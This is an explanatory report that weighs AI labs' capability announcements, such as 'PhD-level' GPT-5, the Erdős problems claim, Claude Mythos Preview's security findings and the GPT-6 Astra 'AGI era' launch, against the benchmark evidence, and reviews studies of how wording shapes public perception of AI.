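OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published on 7 August, said the model would put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". At a briefing before the launch, Sam Altman compared talking to GPT-3 with talking to a high school student, and GPT-4 with a college student. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like" a PhD-level expert. At the launch he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* reports that he also called it a "significant step along our path to AGI".

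These claims were based on strong benchmark results in mathematics, programming and health. OpenAI had also found that GPT-5 outperformed its other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here. Can it put OpenAI back on top?* (2025). A comparison with earlier models shows that GPT-5 improved, but not that it performs like someone with a PhD, because the earlier models' level is also in question.

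Altman did not specify which of an expert's abilities he meant. Universities award PhDs for original research, usually after years of work in one narrow field, so no one is a PhD-level expert in "anything". Benchmarks best measure one part of expertise, answering difficult questions in many fields. Expertise also includes remembering last month's experiment, which GPT-5 could not do.

Some experienced users were unimpressed. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, PJ Hagerty, who leads the company's AI advocacy, responds "It does not" to the claim that GPT-5 talks like a PhD-level expert. Hagerty still thought the model was a leap forward for everyday business work. Two of Hagerty's colleagues tried it for programming and went back to the models they had been using. These opinions date from the first days after the launch and are better evidence of disappointed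 expectations than of how GPT-5 compares with a scientist.

OpenAI published better evidence four months later. *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark with 100 short-answer questions at the level of international science olympiads and 60 tasks that a scientist with a PhD might meet during research. Each research task has a 10-point marking scheme, and a model needs at least 7 points to pass. GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, had reached 92% on GPQA, but it scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

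OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so the 25% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was worse than a typical scientist. OpenAI had also discarded some tasks that its own models could solve, which made the test harder for them, and it used GPT-5 to mark the answers. "PhD-level" could therefore refer to a test on which the model was almost perfect or to one on which it failed three tasks out of four. OpenAI also reported that scientists were using its models to shorten some work from weeks to hours, but still relied on human judgement to choose the problems and check the results.

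### Ten Erdős problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Paul Erdős's problems. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, another mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" there and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he added that they had all been open for decades.

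GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. Nobody had tested whether it could prove these results. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution, so Sellke was correct to describe the problems as "listed as open", but Weil was wrong to call them "previously unsolved". The mistake was easy to miss because "find" a solution can mean either invent it or look it up.

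Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who led AI research at rival companies, mocked it, and Weil deleted it. A more modest announcement would have been true and still worth making, because the person who keeps the list had missed ten solutions. A model that can find them is useful to mathematicians even if it proves nothing itself.

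In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It published the result with supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom himself, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). Unlike Weil's mistaken claim seven months earlier, this one rested on a new and valid argument, which showed that language models could do more than look up old mathematics.

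### Claude Mythos, a model few people could test

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Its evidence was that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 companies and other organisations that maintain important software, and did not plan to make it generally available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a full report on a model without selling it.

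The claim covers both finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the program do something its owner has forbidden. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of both abilities. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

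The Firefox comparison used a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%. In the original test, Mythos Preview still did much better than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions, but that result is a poor guide to how often it could break into an ordinary, up-to-date browser.

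Outsiders could not check most of the thousands of flaws, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document changes the code. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

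Anthropic also hired security experts to review 198 of the reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The company estimated that, if this rate held, it would have more than a thousand further critical flaws. But it sends the flaws that look most serious to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

#### Was it hype?

Some critics suspected that Anthropic was creating excitement about an unfinished model ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several security benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Anthropic's defenders replied that businesses do not usually advertise a product by calling it dangerous. This defence is weak, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Even if Anthropic had a commercial motive, its claim could still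 be true.

Anthropic's own explanation was about exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one. The company wanted defenders to fix important software before other developers had similar models, and wanted time to build safeguards that would block dangerous requests.

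*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. No one was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

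In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Critics who thought the two models were equal had often relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on nearly saturated benchmarks.

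Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. A better model may explain the increase, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools. Mozilla, by contrast, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers.

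Epoch concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The evidence supports that conclusion for exploitation, but for discovery it supports high ability more clearly than a sudden leap. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, the public version passed risky requests to a weaker model, while approved organisations could use the same model as Claude Mythos 5. The timing fits both the company's explanation that it needed safeguards first and the suspicion that the model had not been ready in April.

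### What recurs, and what held up

In three of the five cases, the public could not use the model that achieved the impressive results. OpenAI released o1-preview instead of o1 and later sold a different version of o3 from the one with those results, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners. Prospective buyers need results for the version on sale, run with the computation that customers will get.

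The necessary qualifications were usually also public, but less prominent than the claim. OpenAI said that o1 was not better than a PhD in every respect, ARC Prize disclosed o3's training and costs, and Sellke wrote "listed as open". Each qualification was lost when someone shortened the message. Sellke's was lost in a single retelling by Weil, a senior executive at OpenAI.

The meaning of "PhD-level" also broadened. In September 2024, OpenAI used it for accuracy on a named test in three sciences, and eleven months later Altman applied it to "anything". The broader claim was harder to refute because Altman named no task on which GPT-5 could clearly fail. Weil's post was the only one of the five announcements whose central claim was plainly false. It was also the easiest to check, because he gave a specific number of problems on a public list, and the man who kept the list could correct him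 at once. Altman never had to withdraw his description of GPT-5, although it had much less evidence behind it than OpenAI's claim about o1.

Several statements proved accurate, and some were too cautious. o1 did beat the recruited experts on GPQA, and its successors scored far higher than the experts. ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version scored below 3%. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's abilities before long, and GPT-5.5 soon came close on several tests. Anthropic had also described its own findings as a minimum, and by early June its partners had themselves found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

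## Did the launch of GPT-6 Astra show that AGI had arrived?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 did not show that AGI had arrived, although it came with strong evidence that AI systems had become far better at learning unfamiliar games. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said he personally thought the company had reached AGI, but did not define the term. The number most often cited in support came from a single benchmark, whose creators declined to call Astra AGI.

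### What the executives said

At a briefing for reporters on the day of the launch, Brockman said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). He also imagined people asking in a couple of years when AGI was created. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

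Brockman did not formally declare that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report from The New Stack that Brockman was asked directly whether OpenAI was declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, since the Microsoft clause no longer existed, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but makes no claim about AGI.

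Brockman had been less definite about the model before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He says "we're into the AGI era now" but adds that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. The phrase "AGI era" suits that view because it doesn't require agreement that AGI already exists.

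Two days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. But Information Age reports that he also suggested AGI was more or less here. Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, which gives Huang a commercial interest in the claim. The claim could still be true, but it can't be checked without a definition of AGI. Forrester says Huang's post sounded like marketing, but argues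 that a modest form of AGI has arrived and that critics such as Marcus have shifted the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

### From a remark to a headline

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, accurately reports that Brockman was stating a personal belief and left users to judge the model. However, the headline attributes his closing line to the company. In the more cautious title in the page's code, OpenAI says that Astra "may represent AGI".

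Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, then defines AGI, using OpenAI's Charter, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, uses a different OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Brockman had specified neither definition, so the two articles gave readers different claims.

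Constantin's headline is close to what Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there", but it leaves out his previous sentence, in which he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves". A larger change is that the headline presents an executive's opinion as a company's finding. Some outlets avoided this. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, put the lower of two test scores first and didn't mention AGI in the headline.

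### One model, two scores

Both scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions in which players score higher by using fewer actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes for later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official harness of the time treated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of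 its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize could not read. It also used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

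ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
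| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on effort, although it did better with none than with a little. Effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness.

The 96.7% doesn't mean that the games can be solved without reasoning in the problem-solving sense, since a model can also work things out in its visible output or in computation that produces no text. But it does make it less clear that preserving hidden reasoning explains the whole gap, because a model that writes little or none leaves the adapter little to preserve. Part of the improvement may come from compaction or from another difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize's table does not separate these effects.

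OpenAI's launch post lists Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The post doesn't mention that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, or that Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. Many outlets repeated the comparison, including The Next Web, which later admitted its mistake and gave the like-for-like figures of 62.7% and 7.8%. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol under the same conditions, whereas the launch table implies about thirteen times.

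One could also compare the two models in OpenAI's harness. In July, OpenAI tested Sol on the benchmark's public games, where it scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. If the same ratio held for the unpublished games used in the main test, Sol would have scored about 22% on them with those features. This is only a rough estimate because the games differ, but Astra's lead would still be very large.

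### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. This argument has some merit, since a system with general intelligence should be able to cope with an awkward interface. Astra's visible notes show that it partly did, by inventing a compact shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next.

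The case for the Provider Adapter is that it tests models as customers use them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way. ARC Prize's François Chollet accepted much of this argument in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but allows general settings "that are available to all API users" (an API is the interface software developers use to access a model). He concedes that companies' different settings create "a potential parity issue" but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

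A common interface can also favour one company by accident. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. Opus 5's score of 30.2% also depends on the harness. The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level in one built by Nvidia.

The standard harness is still the better choice for ranking models, as long as its interface suits them about equally well. But there is a stronger case for using the Provider Adapter to judge a claim about AGI, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Brockman told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn and adapt, and that the way its memory works is a detail. On that view, both the test and the company's claim should be about the whole system.

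ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such tools. It now publishes standard and Provider Adapter results side by side.

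### Human parity, on one benchmark

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but Astra's results refuted that. It now observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays within the human range of efficiency.

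Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, may be above a typical person's. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% was on different games, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat that score as a failure.

OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation doesn't mention the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* correctly presented the quotation as third-party verification of a genuine jump, but described the model as reaching human parity "on novel problem-solving", which is a much wider claim. The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* translated Kamradt's "our human action-efficiency baseline" as a baseline set by OpenAI, so Japanese readers could not tell that an outside organisation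 had measured it.

ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike much of what people do. The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, and the games test only a few.

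Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar point to Information Age. He said that ARC-AGI-3 tests "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and omits many other aspects of human intelligence. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that any result could settle whether Astra is AGI while "AGI" has no stable definition. Her objection also applies to a confident claim that Astra is *not* AGI, so she concludes only that the public evidence does not establish that it is.

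### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies and found that several results had changed. OpenAI first blamed a software bug and then an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose why it withdrew the post, but that the reason had nothing to do with the results.

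| Result | First copy, 3 September | That evening | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

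A lower hallucination rate is better, and the ExploitBench row is OpenAI's internal version of a cybersecurity test. By 5 September all five results had returned to their original values, so the changes gave Astra no lasting advantage in these rows. But the evening version, which made Astra look more accurate and further ahead in mathematics, was the first that most people could open. Some other edits favoured rivals, such as small increases for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

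OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means repeating tests under different conditions to maximise the score. They complained that the model's technical documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. If the test had 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 2 points, and a fall to 2% could easily be chance. If it had 1,000, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

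The company's explanations for the ExploitBench result are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning effort that Sol's customers could not buy, which suggests that this figure was too high. But in a footnote to the post as it stood on 10 September, the company attributed the 5.5% figure to a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face, which suggests that 5.5% was too low.

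OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and later published 99.9%, but the apparent improvement comes from reporting a different effort setting. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure is the result at high effort, the best of the six, and OpenAI's post states that it reports the highest score at any effort setting. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the days before a launch. He would like companies to say what has changed when they revise a result.

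### Little change on a broader index

Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. That was the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to the company's summary quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). In programming, however, Astra equalled Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

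The totals are equal, but individual results changed considerably in both directions. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on a test of knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, and that its rating for long professional tasks rose by about 80 Elo points. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of them. On another benchmark, which weights tasks by their economic value, Astra's rating fell by about as much. It also did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

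Those regressions are directly relevant to the Charter's definition of AGI, which Franzen linked to the launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI's results omitted one of its own benchmarks of economic work. The published results include 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from Sol's 18.1%, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, up from 53.6%. The table gives no human scores, so these gains over an earlier model cannot show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

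### Which tests of AGI had anyone run?

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that it used many tests because none is generally accepted. It also notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

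ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a proposed test that an outside body had run on Astra itself. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals: Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The earlier models' results make it likely that Astra would do as well, but they don't prove it, since Artificial Analysis had just found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on several tasks.

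The society's survey also covers proposals that need a robot, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, based on the jobs people are paid to do. According to the survey, some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra. In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, but Marcus and Brundage at least specified in advance what would count.

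Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. The proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra rewrote it for a proof checker and verified the result. As the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, and so perhaps about an "AGI era", but people who used Astra in September were not using the model that found it.

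The launch post describes mathematical results from Astra itself. For more than ten years, the strongest proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in which one term had not changed for over 80 years. These results are better evidence of Astra's ability than the larger result, which came from another model.

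### What rivals scored by November

Other models soon caught up on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% a day later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. The list doesn't state which harness produced each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says results may come from either, so differences of a point or two mean little. Smaller models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

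These results make it less likely that Astra's score was a quirk of OpenAI's software, because two other companies reached the same range within eleven weeks. They also make the score a poor reason to single out Astra as the first AGI, since anyone who thinks 99.9% was enough has to explain why 97% is not, or accept that Google and Anthropic have built AGI too. Before the launch, Brockman told Stratechery that the threshold might lie at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. That fits this record better than his suggestion to reporters that people might eventually settle on Astra.

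## Do announcements change what people expect of AI and what they do?

People's expectations of AI often change around announcements, but it is hard to tell whether the wording changed them, because a claim and new evidence usually arrive on the same day. Someone who brought forward a forecast of AGI on 3 September 2026 may have reacted to the phrase "AGI era", to GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, or to both. Sociologists of expectations face the same difficulty in the case histories they study, because the promises and the technology developed together.

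A randomised experiment can separate the two. Researchers could give each of four groups a short text about a model, varying the verb and the test results independently, and ask how likely the model is to manage an unfamiliar task. With invented numbers, the average answers might be:

| | Modest results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|
| "Writes out steps" | 40% | 55% |
| "Can reason" | 46% | 61% |

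Here the wording adds 6 points and the results add 15. Surveys before and after a real launch would show only the total rise from 40% to 61%, not how much of it came from the wording and how much from the results.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether human-like wording changes people's views of AI. The researchers surveyed four groups before and after they read a packet about one of two kinds of AI system, written in either human-like or neutral language. A fifth group instead read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that the experiment could detect a change in views. If those articles change people's views and the human-like wording doesn't, the reason can't be that one reading session is too short to have an effect.

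Surveys of news audiences are weaker evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, links differences in how European media present AI to differences in what the public thinks of it. Journalists may have shaped those attitudes, or they may write for readers who already held them.

### The same system in different words

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave 397 people one of ten terms for a decision-making system, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", and told them nothing else about it. People thought a system called "artificial intelligence" was more capable than one called "machine learning" or an "algorithm". The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in how competent people thought the system was.

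The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Grander terms had made the system sound more capable in general, but the term made no detectable difference to these judgments. On a five-point scale, the average rating for every term was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence", while average ratings differed by up to 1.8 points between tasks.

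In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. Overall, they trusted the system more when it was described as an algorithm, a robot or a sophisticated statistical model than when it was described as "artificial intelligence". So the term that suggested the most competence did not lead to the most trust. Of all the terms, "sophisticated statistical model" led to the most trust for evaluating employees and the least for assigning work.

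These terms are not exact synonyms. A robot, for example, has a body. People who know only the name have to guess what the system is, so some of the differences may arise because they sensibly imagine different machines. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from a 2018 survey of Americans, reports an experiment with a more specific question, whether the technology should be carefully managed. Changing "AI" to "robots" or "AI and robots" did not change the answers.

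Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closer to isolating the effect of human-like language. They wrote two short pitches for each of 16 invented products, one with words such as "know", "decide" or "tell" and one without. Each of 954 participants saw pairs of similar products, one described in each style. When asked which they would trust for their own use, participants picked the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points either way, so any average effect was small.

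An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects. In the first round, people preferred recommender systems and personal assistants when the pitch used verbs of thinking, the type closest to "reason". When the researchers moved those verbs to tutoring and shopping apps, the preference disappeared there but persisted for the recommenders and assistants, whose pitches now used verbs of action such as "monitor" and "choose". The product seems to have mattered more than the type of verb. Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong, and one would trust AI "more to transport goods than people".

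Longer messages have had clearer effects on belief. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people without specialist knowledge one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. For cognitive capacities alone, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. The companion video did not increase trust, which averaged 4.31 in that group and 4.77 among people who saw the tool video.

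In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues also measured behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, differences that chance could easily produce. The machine video made people warier of the contradictory answers. Those who watched it accepted 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all groups.

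The follow-up took place in August 2025, nine months after the first experiment. OpenAI had announced and released o3 in between, yet ratings of cognitive capacities, which included "reasoning about things", fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because people had grown more familiar with the technology. The two samples were recruited slightly differently, so the fall may not be real, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each launch raises the public's opinion of what models can do. Working with Theta also lowered the ratings among people who had seen the companion or tool video.

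A product's design can affect how people see it, apart from any announcement. In the experiment in *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed either no "thinking" before its replies or one of two kinds, emotionally supportive or expert. The display affected how much empathy and understanding people saw in the chatbot and how much they trusted it. This is relevant to reasoning models, many of which show users some form of their chain of thought. But the displays differed in content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of calling them "thinking".

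In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant with one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People noticed that the assistant with three functions could do more, but no other main effect remained significant after correction for testing six outcomes. In particular, the rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. With about 135 people in each group compared, the experiment would probably not have detected effects smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

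None of these experiments isolates the verb "reason", and none compares a real laboratory's announcement with a literal account of the same results. They measured responses within minutes of a single message, whereas a buyer or an official may hear "reasoning model" hundreds of times. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or the effect could fade as people use the product. On present evidence, wording can change what people believe about a system's mind, but there is little to show that it changes what they do.

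### How a question moves a date

Forecasts of AGI depend more directly on wording, because the wording determines what people are forecasting. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the US public, given no definitions, had median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. Many researchers treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing, but the public expected AGI three years earlier.

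Future of Life Institute's *Americans Want Regulation or Prohibition of Superhuman AI* uses the term "expert-level" AI instead of "AGI". In the survey, 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, calls the first figure "the majority of those surveyed", though it is just under half.

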